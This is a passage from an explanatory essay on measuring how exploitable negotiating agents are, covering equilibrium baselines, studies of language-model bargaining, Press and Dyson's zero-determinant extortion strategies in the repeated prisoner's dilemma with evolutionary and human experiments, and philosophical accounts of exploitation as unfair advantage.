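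Finding a particular equilibrium is harder still. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that pays one player at least a given amount, so finding that player's best equilibrium is at least as hard. It is also NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium reaches a given total payoff, and whether there is more than one equilibrium. In a large game, an evaluator may therefore be unable to tell whether the choice of reference equilibrium matters. Goldberg and colleagues prove that finding the equilibrium that the tracing procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. These are worst-case results, and solvers work well on small payoff tables.

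Correlated equilibria are much easier, because a linear program can find them. Let $q(a,b)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends action $a$ to the agent and $b$ to the partner. The agent's highest correlated-equilibrium payoff is the solution to

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{a,b}q(a,b)\,u_i(a,b)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_b q(a,b)\,[u_i(a,b)-u_i(a',b)]\ge 0\quad\text{for all } a,a',\\ & \sum_a q(a,b)\,[u_j(a,b)-u_j(a,b')]\ge 0\quad\text{for all } b,b',\\ & \sum_{a,b}q(a,b)=1,\quad q(a,b)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

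The middle two lines ensure that neither player gains by replacing a recommended action with another. Minimising the same sum gives the agent's lowest payoff, and maximising $u_i+u_j$ gives the utilitarian choice.

Free-text negotiation has too many possible policies for such a program. One alternative is to study a smaller game. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treat each language model as a single strategy for dividing a set of items, estimate the payoffs between models, and look for equilibria of the resulting game. Adding or removing a model can therefore change the reference equilibrium.

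### Language models compared with an equilibrium

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, uses Nash equilibrium as a baseline. It places models in auctions, markets and public goods games with computable equilibria and compares the outcomes with the equilibrium predictions. It also tests the models against rational and adversarial opponents. Across several settings, the models conceded too much, gave in to anchoring and strategic pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes. The paper concludes that their strategies are exploitable.

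But departing from equilibrium can leave everyone better off in a public goods game or another social dilemma, and it can help an agent in bargaining. When one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, standard theory predicts that the other will accept any positive amount. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that models often reject low offers, as people do, unless told to act as purely rational maximisers. In the negotiation over 100 units, an agent known to reject anything that nets it less than 20 would get 20 from a best-responding partner instead of the predicted 0, so its equilibrium-relative loss is −20. The tests against rational opponents are therefore better evidence of exploitability than the distance from equilibrium play.

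The rules of a negotiation can sometimes settle which equilibrium to use. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by $\delta_i$ for the agent and $\delta_j$ for the partner. If the agent proposes first, the only equilibrium without empty threats gives it this share of the surplus:

$$\frac{1-\delta_j}{1-\delta_i\delta_j}.$$

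With a surplus of 40 and both discount factors at 0.9, the agent gets about 21. If its own factor is 0.8 instead, it gets about 14, because this baseline includes the advantage of the more patient side.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that a developer can also set an agent's patience in the prompt. This patience accounted for 90% of the explained variance in how the surplus was divided, but it may differ from the real cost of delay to the agent's owner. An evaluator should therefore calculate the baseline from the owner's patience. Using the patience in the prompt would lower the baseline for an agent told to hurry and hide some of its loss. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses Rubinstein's model only as a reference for the case where both sides know the buyer's type. For its own negotiations, where the type is private, the benchmark is an equilibrium that predicts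 agreement within two rounds whenever a trade would benefit both sides.

Other researchers use bargaining solutions. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) scored buyers and sellers on 160 tasks by whether their agreements came close to the highest possible joint payoff and whether the Nash product was high enough for the deal to count as fair. Claude came close to the highest joint payoff in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, but only 8.5% and 8.1% also passed the fairness test. That test is lenient, since it would accept a 72 to 28 split of a fully efficient deal. Models also don't seem to be converging on a convention that could serve as the reference. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that frontier models settle into distinct, model-specific bargaining patterns.

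### Reporting a range

An evaluator with no good reason to prefer one equilibrium can report the agent's smallest and largest loss over all of them. In Bach or Stravinsky, the range is −8/3 to 0 for an agent that always plays B, −2/3 to 2 for one that always plays S, and 1/3 to 3 for one that tosses its own coin. The agent does worse than at every equilibrium if the whole range is above zero, and at least as well as at every equilibrium if none of it is. When the range crosses zero, as it does for the agent that always plays S, whether the agent has lost anything depends on a norm that the evaluator should state.

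Calculating the exact range over Nash equilibria may be infeasible, but the linear program gives a range that contains it, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. An agent that loses against every correlated equilibrium therefore also loses against every Nash equilibrium. The two ranges coincide in Bach or Stravinsky, but the correlated range can be wider in other games, so it may cross zero only because of equilibria that require a mediator.

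In long repeated games, the folk theorem makes the full range of losses too wide to be much use, so it helps to keep only outcomes that some impartial principle selects. In the prisoner's dilemma without a known end, all four bargaining solutions select mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat's loss per round, which ranged from −2 to 1.33, is then exactly 0, and an unconditional cooperator's loss is 3. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, the principles still select different outcomes, and the loss of an agent that always plays S ranges from 0 to 2.

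## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

If the players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma don't know which round will be the last, equilibria can give the agent an average payoff of anything from 1 to nearly 4.33 per round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can narrow this range by choosing a policy that keeps the two players' average payoffs on a fixed straight line, whatever the other player does. Some of these policies give the player using them most of the benefit of cooperation, and the other player still does best by cooperating.

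### How one player can tie the two payoffs together

Suppose the partner fixes a memory-one policy, which depends only on the previous round, and the agent replies with any policy it likes. The partner's policy consists of its probabilities of cooperating, $p_1$ to $p_4$, after the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the partner's move written first. Let $q_1$ to $q_4$ be the agent's probabilities of cooperating after the same four outcomes. The agent gains nothing by remembering more than one round, because Press and Dyson prove that against a memory-one policy, any policy with a longer memory leads to the same average payoffs as some memory-one policy.

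After outcome $k$, the probabilities of CC, CD, DC and DD in the next round are

$$p_kq_k,\quad p_k(1-q_k),\quad (1-p_k)q_k,\quad (1-p_k)(1-q_k).$$

The game is therefore a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of each next state depend only on the current one. Let $M$ be the four-by-four matrix whose rows are these probabilities, and let $v$ list the long-run share of rounds that end in each outcome. These shares stay the same from one round to the next, so $vM=v$. The partner's payoffs in the four outcomes are $S_j=(3,0,5,1)$ and the agent's are $S_i=(3,5,0,1)$. Their average payoffs are $u_j=v\cdot S_j$ and $u_i=v\cdot S_i$.

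Press and Dyson write these averages as determinants. Since $v(M-I)=0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $v$ is proportional to the cofactors of the last column of $M-I$. (A cofactor is the signed determinant that remains after deleting an entry's row and column.) If we replace the last column by any four numbers $f$, the determinant of the new matrix is therefore $v\cdot f$ times a constant that does not depend on $f$. Adding the first column to the second and third does not change the determinant, which becomes

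$$D(f)=\begin{vmatrix}p_1q_1-1&p_1-1&q_1-1&f_1\\p_2q_2&p_2-1&q_2&f_2\\p_3q_3&p_3&q_3-1&f_3\\p_4q_4&p_4&q_4&f_4\end{vmatrix},\qquad v\cdot f=\frac{D(f)}{D(\mathbf 1)},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The agent's probabilities do not appear in the second column, so the partner controls it alone. Suppose the partner chooses its policy so that

$$(p_1-1,\;p_2-1,\;p_3,\;p_4)=\alpha S_j+\beta S_i+\gamma\mathbf 1.$$

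If we set $f$ equal to the right-hand side, the matrix has two identical columns and its determinant is zero. Hence

$$\alpha u_j+\beta u_i+\gamma=0$$

whatever the agent does. Press and Dyson call such policies zero-determinant policies. They exist only for values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a proof without determinants. Each entry of the second column is the probability that the partner cooperates in the next round, minus 1 if it cooperated in the current one. This is the expected change in the partner's cooperation from one round to the next. When these changes are summed over many rounds, all but the first and last terms cancel, so their long-run average is zero. If the changes are a linear combination of the two players' payoffs,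 the same combination of their average payoffs must also be zero.

Press and Dyson show that a player can use this result to set the other player's average payoff anywhere from 1 to 3, but cannot set its own. For example, if the partner cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the agent averages exactly 2 whatever it does. Every reply is then a best response, but the partner's own average ranges from 0.75 if the agent always defects to 3.67 if it always cooperates. If an evaluator measured the partner's own loss, the result would depend entirely on how ties between best responses were broken.

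### Extortion

An extortioner chooses the line on which its surplus over mutual defection is a fixed multiple $\chi$ of the other player's:

$$u_j-1=\chi\,(u_i-1),\qquad \chi>1.$$

To enforce it, the partner sets the second column equal to $\phi[(S_j-\mathbf 1)-\chi(S_i-\mathbf 1)]$, where $\phi$ is a small positive number. With our payoffs this gives

$$p_1=1-2\phi(\chi-1),\quad p_2=1-\phi(4\chi+1),\quad p_3=\phi(\chi+4),\quad p_4=0.$$

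All four are valid probabilities if $\phi$ is at most $1/(4\chi+1)$. For $\chi=3$ the limit is 1/13, and setting $\phi$ to half of that gives probabilities of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. The extortioner usually cooperates after mutual cooperation, sometimes cooperates after taking advantage of the other player, and never cooperates after mutual defection.

Suppose the agent always cooperates. If $c$ is the extortioner's long-run rate of cooperation, then

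$$c=\tfrac{11}{13}c+\tfrac{7}{26}(1-c),$$

so $c=7/11$. The extortioner gets 3 in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The agent gets 3 in 7/11 of the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, in the required ratio of three to one. The table compares this with other replies.

| Agent's reply to the extortioner | Extortioner's average | Agent's average |
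|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Cooperate only if both made the same move last time | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

The agent can earn at most 21/11 against the extortioner. Both players' payoffs rise together along the extortioner's line, and if the agent always cooperates, they reach the point where the line meets the edge of the possible payoffs. At that edge, one player's average payoff can rise only if the other's falls.

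Raising $\chi$ increases the extortioner's payoff, up to a limit of 13/3, but lowers the agent's best payoff towards 1, where the agent no longer has a reason to cooperate. When $\chi=1$, both players earn the same average payoff, and tit-for-tat is one of the policies that enforce this.

Press and Dyson also simulated an extorted player that repeatedly made small changes to its policy to raise its own payoff. With $\chi=5$, all ten plotted runs ended with the extortioner at its maximum payoff, about 3.94, and the other player at about 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens.

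### Whether the extorted agent is exploited

An agent that gives in to an extortioner with $\chi=3$ gets nearly twice its security value of 1, and no other policy would do better against this partner. But it gets 1.09 less than it would from mutual cooperation, while the partner gets 0.73 more. The partner has exploited it relative to a baseline of mutual cooperation, although both players are better off than under mutual defection.

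Looking only at the agent's final policy can also hide how the extortion works. The best response to an unconditional cooperator is to always defect, which earns 5, while extortion earns only 3.73. Extortion is worthwhile because an agent that adapts would stop cooperating with a partner that always defected. The weakness is in how the agent adapts. An extortioner can exploit it by committing to a policy and waiting, and some learning algorithms learn to do this on their own.

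Press and Dyson compare extortion to an ultimatum game, in which one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An agent that understands the extortioner's plan can defect in the hope of better terms. Defecting hurts both players, and it achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its policy and stopped watching the game, as in their example.

### Relative payoff as a definition

Another way to define exploitability is by how far a partner can get ahead of the agent:

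$$\max_{\sigma}\,\big[u_j(\pi,\sigma)-u_i(\pi,\sigma)\big].$$

*Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang and Lin, 2017) identifies the memory-one policies that never earn less than the other player in the long run. Apart from a few special cases in which the first move decides the outcome, these are the policies with $p_4=0$ and $p_2+p_3\le1$. The probabilities are now the agent's, and each pair of moves lists the agent's own move first.

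The first condition is necessary because an agent that sometimes cooperates after mutual defection would fall behind a partner that always defects. For the second, consider a partner that cooperates only after mutual defection. Whenever this partner cooperates, the agent defects and gains 5 points on it. The partner then defects until both have defected again. Before that happens, the agent cooperates alone for an average of $p_3/(1-p_2)$ rounds, losing 5 points to the partner in each. The agent stays level or ahead only if this average is at most 1. It is 7/13 for our extortion policy and 1 for tit-for-tat.

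Researchers call a policy that never falls behind the other player a rival, but such a policy does not necessarily do well. They call a policy a partner if it cooperates fully with a copy of itself and never lets the other player average more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. The next table applies the measures to an agent that itself uses each policy, with long-run averages per round and mutual cooperation as the baseline. The generous policy is another zero-determinant policy. It cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4, which keeps the agent's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 at twice the other player's.

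| Agent's policy | Partner gain | Own loss | Security shortfall | Partner's largest lead | Payoff against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Generous | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Extortion, $\chi=3$ | −1.09 | −0.73 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A partner can earn more than the generous policy only by giving up some of its own payoff. A partner that always defects averages 1.89 while the agent averages 0.78, but the partner could have averaged 3 by cooperating. Judging agents by relative payoff therefore penalizes the generous policy even though no partner has a selfish reason to take advantage of it. Like adding gain and loss together, this measure assumes that the two players' payoffs have a common unit, but it also requires a common zero.

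Extortion is the least exploitable policy in the table as measured by own loss, but two extortioners playing each other get only 1 each. Each one's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. They eventually reach mutual defection, and then neither cooperates first.

Tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival in this table, but one accidental defection can lead two tit-for-tat players to take turns defecting. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search for more complex policies that are also both, called "friendly rivals". A tiny fraction of deterministic policies with three rounds of memory qualified. One of them, CAPRI, has rules simple enough to state in plain language, and it decisively outcompeted other policies in simulated evolution.

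### Policies that make extortion unprofitable

A policy is called unbending if an extortioner earns less against it when the extortioner demands more. The generous policy above is an example. It confines the two players' average payoffs to one line and the extortioner confines them to another, so the payoffs must lie where the lines cross. The table lists the extortioner's average payoff first and the agent's second.

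| Extortioner's $\chi$ | Agent always cooperates | Agent plays the generous policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 |

A partner that can change $\chi$ should raise it against the unconditional cooperator and lower it to 1 against the generous policy. But with $\chi=3$, holding out earns the agent 0.51 less per round than giving in would, and earns the extortioner 1.53 less. Holding out is worthwhile only if the extortioner might lower its demands, or if holding out affects how future partners treat the agent.

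### Extortion in evolving populations

In simulated evolution, players copy policies that earn more, so a successful extortioner soon meets other extortioners. With our payoffs and $\chi=3$, extortioners earn 1 per round against each other, while a single unconditional cooperator among them earns 1.91. Cooperators therefore spread until extortioners make up 4/9 of the population, where both types average 2.52. This mixture is not stable either, because an unconditional defector would average 3.22 in it.

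Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund studied how extortion evolves in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit. Extortion was never the most common policy in their simulations, but it helped cooperation to evolve. Extortioners earn the same as defectors when they meet, so they can spread by chance through a population of defectors. Once defectors are rare, players that repeat a move after a good result and change it after a bad one can take over and cooperate.

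When players could use any memory-one policy, evolution favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten players. In a population that small, holding back one rival noticeably improves a player's relative position. Extortion also did well when two separate populations played each other and one evolved more slowly. In a simulation of hosts and the organisms living inside them, the slower-evolving hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. Extortioners in the host population never had to play each other, and their partners adapted before they did.

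Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, independently found that zero-determinant policies are generally unstable in large populations. They suggested that such policies could succeed if the players using them recognised each other and extorted only other players. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin later found that generous policies, unlike extortion, could dominate evolving populations.

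Tournament results are similar. In 2012, Stewart and Plotkin reran a famous 1980s tournament with some zero-determinant policies added. According to Wang and Lin's summary, a generous policy had the highest average payoff but won no matches. An extortion policy with $\chi=2$ won more matches than any policy except always-defect, but had the second-lowest average payoff.

*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) reports a tournament with 204 policies and 2,000 rounds per match. The same extortion policy won 85% of its matches but came 200th, with an average score of 1.82. The top policy won 23% of its matches and averaged 2.94. The best performers came from an evolutionary search for high scores, and they cooperated with strong players while extorting weak ones. These findings are consistent with Press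 and Dyson's result about memory, which concerns a single match against a fixed memory-one policy. In a tournament, a longer memory can help a player work out whom it is facing.

### Experiments with people

In theory, an extorted player who wants to earn as much money as possible should always cooperate. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this with 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students did not know how many rounds there would be and were not told that their opponent was a program.

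The extortionate programs earned more than the students they faced but less than the generous programs. The strongest extortioner, with $\chi=3$, averaged €0.192 per round, and its opponents about €0.13. The most generous program averaged €0.237, and its opponents about €0.28. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity. Against the strongest extortioner, cooperating in 10% fewer rounds reduced the student's payoff by €0.011 per round and the program's by €0.029. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski interpret students' withholding of cooperation as costly punishment.

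Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students in the earlier study had lacked the time to learn, or had reacted as they would to an unfair person. They had 256 students play against the strongest extortionate and generous programs from that study. Half played 60 rounds and half played 500, and half of each group knew they were playing against a computer.

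Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds. Extortion then averaged 2.94 points per round and generosity 2.26. Students cooperated at similar rates against the two programs, 68% against extortion and 65% against generosity. In the last 60 rounds, extortion's average rose to 3.13, slightly above the payoff for mutual cooperation. When students knew about the computer but played only 60 rounds, the two programs' payoffs did not differ significantly. Against students who did not know, the generous program earned more, and its advantage was larger over 500 rounds than over 60.

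People seem to retaliate less when they know their opponent is a computer. In the 2014 experiment, students cooperated in 81% of rounds after the program had cooperated and 22% after it had defected. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) reports 78% and 61% for the long games against a known computer extortioner. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figures combine all four programs and come from shorter games. The difference matters because an extortioner defects often, so a player who answers defection with defection will rarely find out that constant cooperation earns more.

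In both studies, the extortioner was a program that could not give in. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, instead had 51 pairs of students play each other for 49 rounds. In 18 pairs, one designated player could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead. In another 18, either player could win it, and the other 15 had no bonus.

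Without the bonus, players cooperated in 55% of rounds and some behaved like generous zero-determinant players. In both groups with the bonus, cooperation fell to 35%. Players who behaved like extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted. They earned less from the game than the generous players had, and ended up with more money only because of the bonus, which was worth more than the roughly €9 that an average player in those groups earned from the game. Becks and Milinski identified these extortioners partly by their lead over their partners, so that lead is not independent evidence that extortion works. Becks and Milinski also acknowledge that the behaviour was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense.

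The bonus made relative payoff valuable in itself, so the students were no longer playing an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Other changes to the incentives can also make extortion profitable. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts ended cooperation. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners, and those who extorted averaged 27.1 cents per round, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. The extorters' partners averaged 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

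### Games that end

The enforced relation is exact only over infinitely many rounds or, with a small adjustment, in a game that continues after each round with a fixed probability $w$. Ichinose and Masuda (2018) derive policies that enforce it in the second case in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*. With our payoffs, a player can set the other's expected average payoff if $w$ is at least 1/2, so that the game's expected length is at least two rounds.

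Extortion with $\chi=3$ needs a slightly longer game. The extortioner must defect in the first round, and its later probabilities must satisfy

$$wp_1=1-4\phi,\quad wp_2=1-13\phi,\quad wp_3=7\phi,\quad p_4=0.$$

$\phi$ must be at least $(1-w)/4$ so that $p_1$ doesn't exceed 1, and at most 1/13 so that $p_2$ isn't negative. Both conditions can hold only if $w$ is at least 9/13, or about 0.69, which means the game must last at least 3.25 rounds on average. When $w$ is 9/13, an agent that always cooperates still has an expected payoff of 21/11 per round, and the extortioner has 41/11.

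If the number of rounds is fixed, the relation holds only approximately. When $\chi=3$, an extortioner that defects first has an expected total surplus at least three times the agent's, and at most $1/\phi$ points above that multiple. In the experiments with $\chi=3$, $\phi$ was 1/13, so the excess over 60 rounds could be at most 13 points, or 0.22 per round. An agent that knows which round is the last should defect in it, as it should against tit-for-tat.

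### Recognising extortion from play

An extortioner's single moves look much like those of a somewhat unreliable cooperator. Knight and colleagues detect extortion by counting how often a player cooperates after each of the four outcomes. With our payoffs, an extortion policy must satisfy

$$p_4=0,\qquad p_1=\frac{2(p_2+p_3)+1}{3},\qquad p_2+p_3<1.$$

Real records rarely satisfy the equations exactly, so the researchers find the closest set of probabilities that does and use the squared distance to it as a score. They also estimate $\chi$. The method works for policies with any length of memory because it uses only the observed moves.

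Short records can mislead. In one example, a policy with true probabilities of 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 played 20 rounds against a player that alternated between cooperating and defecting. The observed frequencies were 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0, which do not satisfy the equations.

If the agent always cooperates, even a long record can't show whether the partner would punish a defection, because two of the four outcomes never occur. The agent sees only how the partner behaves after both cooperate and after the partner alone defects. A partner that defects now and then, regardless of what the agent does, could produce the same record as one that punishes defection. To tell them apart, the agent would have to defect sometimes and see how the partner responds.

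## Philosophical accounts of exploitation as unfair advantage

An agent that gives in to an extortioner does better than it would under mutual defection and worse than under mutual cooperation, so whether it has lost anything depends on the baseline. Philosophers face the same problem with deals between people. A worker may freely take a sweatshop job that leaves her better off than having no job, and many people still think her employer exploits her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), revised in 2022, defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. The measures of exploitability discussed so far don't consider fairness. A theory of fairness could give an evaluator a reason to choose one baseline over another.

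The negotiation over 100 units is a test case. If the agent accepts a share of 31, it nets 1 unit after its cost of 30, and its partner nets the other 39 of the 40 units of surplus. The agent does better than its security value of 0. Suppose for now that both players are people negotiating for themselves.

### The non-worseness claim

The argument that this deal is acceptable starts from the partner's freedom to refuse it. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a 1996 book on exploitation, called the argument's central premise the non-worseness claim. If one side has a right not to deal, dealing cannot be morally worse than not dealing, as long as both sides consent, both benefit and nobody else suffers.

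Ferguson (2024) sets out a closely related argument in *Exploitation's grounding problem*. Suppose the partner is morally permitted to leave the agent with nothing. Offering a share of 31 is morally better, because it benefits the agent. Anything morally better than a permissible act is also permissible, so the offer is permissible even though the division is unfair.

Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the non-worseness claim, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Ferguson thinks many would reject the second step, which assumes that an act is morally better because it makes someone better off. Others could reject the first. Someone who sells generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster helps the victims more than someone who stays at home. We could conclude that the seller is less blameworthy than we thought, or that the person who stays at home is more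 so.

A common view is that the duty to be fair is conditional. The partner need not deal with the agent, but if it does, it must offer fair terms. Ferguson finds this hard to reconcile with the theory that rights protect people's interests. Suppose fair terms would net the agent 20. The agent would rather net 20 than 1, and would rather net 1 than nothing. If its interests are strong enough to give it a right to 20 instead of 1, they should also give it a right not to be left with nothing. But then the partner would not be free to refuse to deal.

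Ferguson's own argument relies on consent. He assumes that an unfair deal is wrong unless something overrides the unfairness, and argues that valid consent overrides it, just as consent makes the punches in a boxing match permissible. On this view, exploitation is wrong only if something such as fraud or coercion makes the consent invalid, and many standard examples of exploitation are not wrong. Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, doubts that consent settles whether exploitation has occurred. He imagines Charlotte, who is in love with Werther and gives away her livelihood to impress him. Werther takes the gifts, offers nothing in return and does not discourage her. Vrousalis thinks Werther exploits her even though her consent is free, rational and informed. The two views are compatible if exploitation can sometimes be permissible.

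Even if the 39 to 1 deal is wrong, that may not mean anyone should prevent it. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) defends the view that a job can be wrongfully exploitative even though third parties should not interfere with it. A ban might leave the worker without the job. But a rule can sometimes improve the terms. If a platform cancelled every agreement that netted either side less than 10, a self-interested partner would offer the agent 40, because it would still net 30 itself. This works only when the partner can afford to offer more. In a highly competitive market it could not, so the rule would only prevent deals.

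### Why the fair baseline needs a separate argument

Vrousalis gives an example with almost the same division as ours. Two people live off common land and have 5 units each. One encloses the land and hires the other to do all the work. This produces a surplus of 96, of which the owner keeps 95 and the worker gets 1, so they end up with 100 and 6. Compared with what they had on the common land, the owner has gained 95 and the worker has lost nothing. Compared with an equal division of the surplus, which would leave each with 53, the owner has gained 47 and the worker has lost 47.

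Using the equal division as the baseline makes the worker's loss visible, but Vrousalis objects that this choice needs a justification that does not itself depend on harm, such as a theory of fairness, rights or domination. The no-deal baseline also has a practical defect. Justice Everywhere's *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* points out that we normally compensate victims by restoring their earlier position, which would leave a sweatshop worker worse off. In the negotiation, restoring the agent's position before the deal would take 1 from it, whereas compensating it for the loss of an even split would give it 19.

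Equal division of the surplus seems a natural standard of fairness, but it works only in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a worker who produces \$10 of value an hour, needs \$2 to subsist and is paid \$3. The employer gets \$7 of the \$8 surplus, which looks exploitative. Now consider a hiker lost in the desert who pays \$1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at \$1 million, she gets 99.9% of the surplus, so equal division would imply that she is exploiting the seller. A division of 39 to 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that the side with 39 is the exploiter.

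### Market prices, past injustice and withdrawal

Wertheimer's standard is the price the parties would agree on in a hypothetical competitive market, without undue pressure or unequal information. John Locke proposed something similar in the seventeenth century. He argued that if anchors usually sell for 100 pounds, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000. Wertheimer uses a hypothetical market rather than the actual market price, as Locke did, because real markets can be unfair.

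In the negotiation, the agent will not accept a share below 30 and the partner will not concede more than 70. In a competitive market with many such agents and few partners, the agents would undercut each other until their share fell to 30, so an agent that gets 31 receives 1 more than the fair price. If partners outnumbered agents, the agents' share would rise to 70, and an agent that accepts 31 would receive 39 less than the fair price. If the numbers were equal, any share between 30 and 70 could be the market price. The players' payoffs give no information about which of these markets is the right comparison.

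Some philosophers reject competitive prices as the standard of fairness. Vrousalis imagines a society in which men are scarce, so women work long hours for low pay while men earn a lot for little work. All prices are competitive, but he thinks the men exploit the women. Unequal information and pressure are also not always unfair. Universities can fairly charge for information their students lack, and a shop does not wrong a customer who pays more for a sandwich because she forgot her lunch.

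On Hillel Steiner's account, exploitation occurs when an earlier injustice makes one side gain more from a deal, and the other gain less, than they otherwise would have. Someone other than the exploiter may have committed that injustice. If a rival unlawfully shut down the agent's other customers, and the agent would otherwise have netted 20, then the agent loses 19 and the partner gains 19. If the agent lacks other customers only because few people want what it offers, the partner does not exploit it. Steiner's later essay *Exploitation takes time* contrasts exploitation with robbery. A robber takes something the victim owns, so we can identify the loss from the act itself, whereas a victim of exploitation has no ownership right to what the exploiter gains, so we have to know what would otherwise have happened to identify the loss. Since robbery is not exploitation in the philosophers' sense,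 a gain for one side and a loss for the other are not enough to establish exploitation.

Past injustice may be neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. Matt Zwolinski gives the example of a traveller stranded in the desert through her own poor planning, whose rescuer demands everything she owns. The demand seems exploitative although nobody had treated her unjustly before. But a builder who charges the normal price to replace a house that an arsonist burned down profits from an injustice without exploiting the owner.

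John Roemer's account applies to groups and has the form of a cooperative game, which specifies what each group could obtain on its own. Let $S$ be a group and $S'$ everyone else in society, with present payoffs $x_S$ and $x_{S'}$. Let $V$ be what each would get if $S$ withdrew with a stated share of society's assets, and let $W(S')$ be what $S'$ would get if it withdrew with only the assets it owns now. $S'$ exploits $S$ if it dominates $S$ and

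$$V(S)>x_S,\qquad V(S')<x_{S'},\qquad W(S')<x_{S'}.$$

The first two conditions mean that $S$ would do better and $S'$ worse after the withdrawal. Roemer added the last one later to ensure that $S'$ gains at the expense of $S$.

The result depends on what $S$ may take with it. In Roemer's feudal exploitation, $S$ would be better off if it left with its own assets, as serfs would have been if they had kept their land and stopped paying their lord. In capitalist exploitation, $S$ would be better off if it left with an equal share per person of all transferable assets, such as land and machines. In socialist exploitation, the equal share also includes skills and talents.

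We can apply the test to the negotiation by treating each player as a group of one. Suppose the partner owns two machines but cannot operate them, and the agent can operate them but owns none. Neither can earn anything alone, so the agent would get 0 if it left with its own assets. That is less than the 1 it gets now, so there is no feudal exploitation. If the agent could leave with one machine and net 15 by itself, while the partner got nothing, all three inequalities would hold. Whether this is capitalist exploitation then depends on whether the partner dominates the agent.

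The table lists these baselines. All the cases are compatible with the same negotiation, in which the agent nets 1 and the partner nets 39.

| Standard | Further fact | Baseline (agent, partner) | Partner's gain | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | Agents would outnumber partners | 0, 40 | −1 | −1 |
| Competitive price | Partners would outnumber agents | 40, 0 | 39 | 39 |
| No prior injustice | They would have split the surplus evenly | 20, 20 | 19 | 19 |
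| No prior injustice | The terms would have been the same | 1, 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdrawal | The agent keeps only its own assets | 0, 0 | 39 | −1 |
| Withdrawal | The agent also takes one machine | 15, 0 | 39 | 14 |

Domination is the least precise part of Roemer's account. He needs it to exclude cases like one from Jon Elster, in which two groups own equal assets and never trade, but each group's way of life affects how hard the other works. One group would be better off alone and the other worse off, yet neither seems to be exploiting anyone. Roemer admitted that his theory was not fully satisfactory without a clear account of domination.

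### Vulnerability and power

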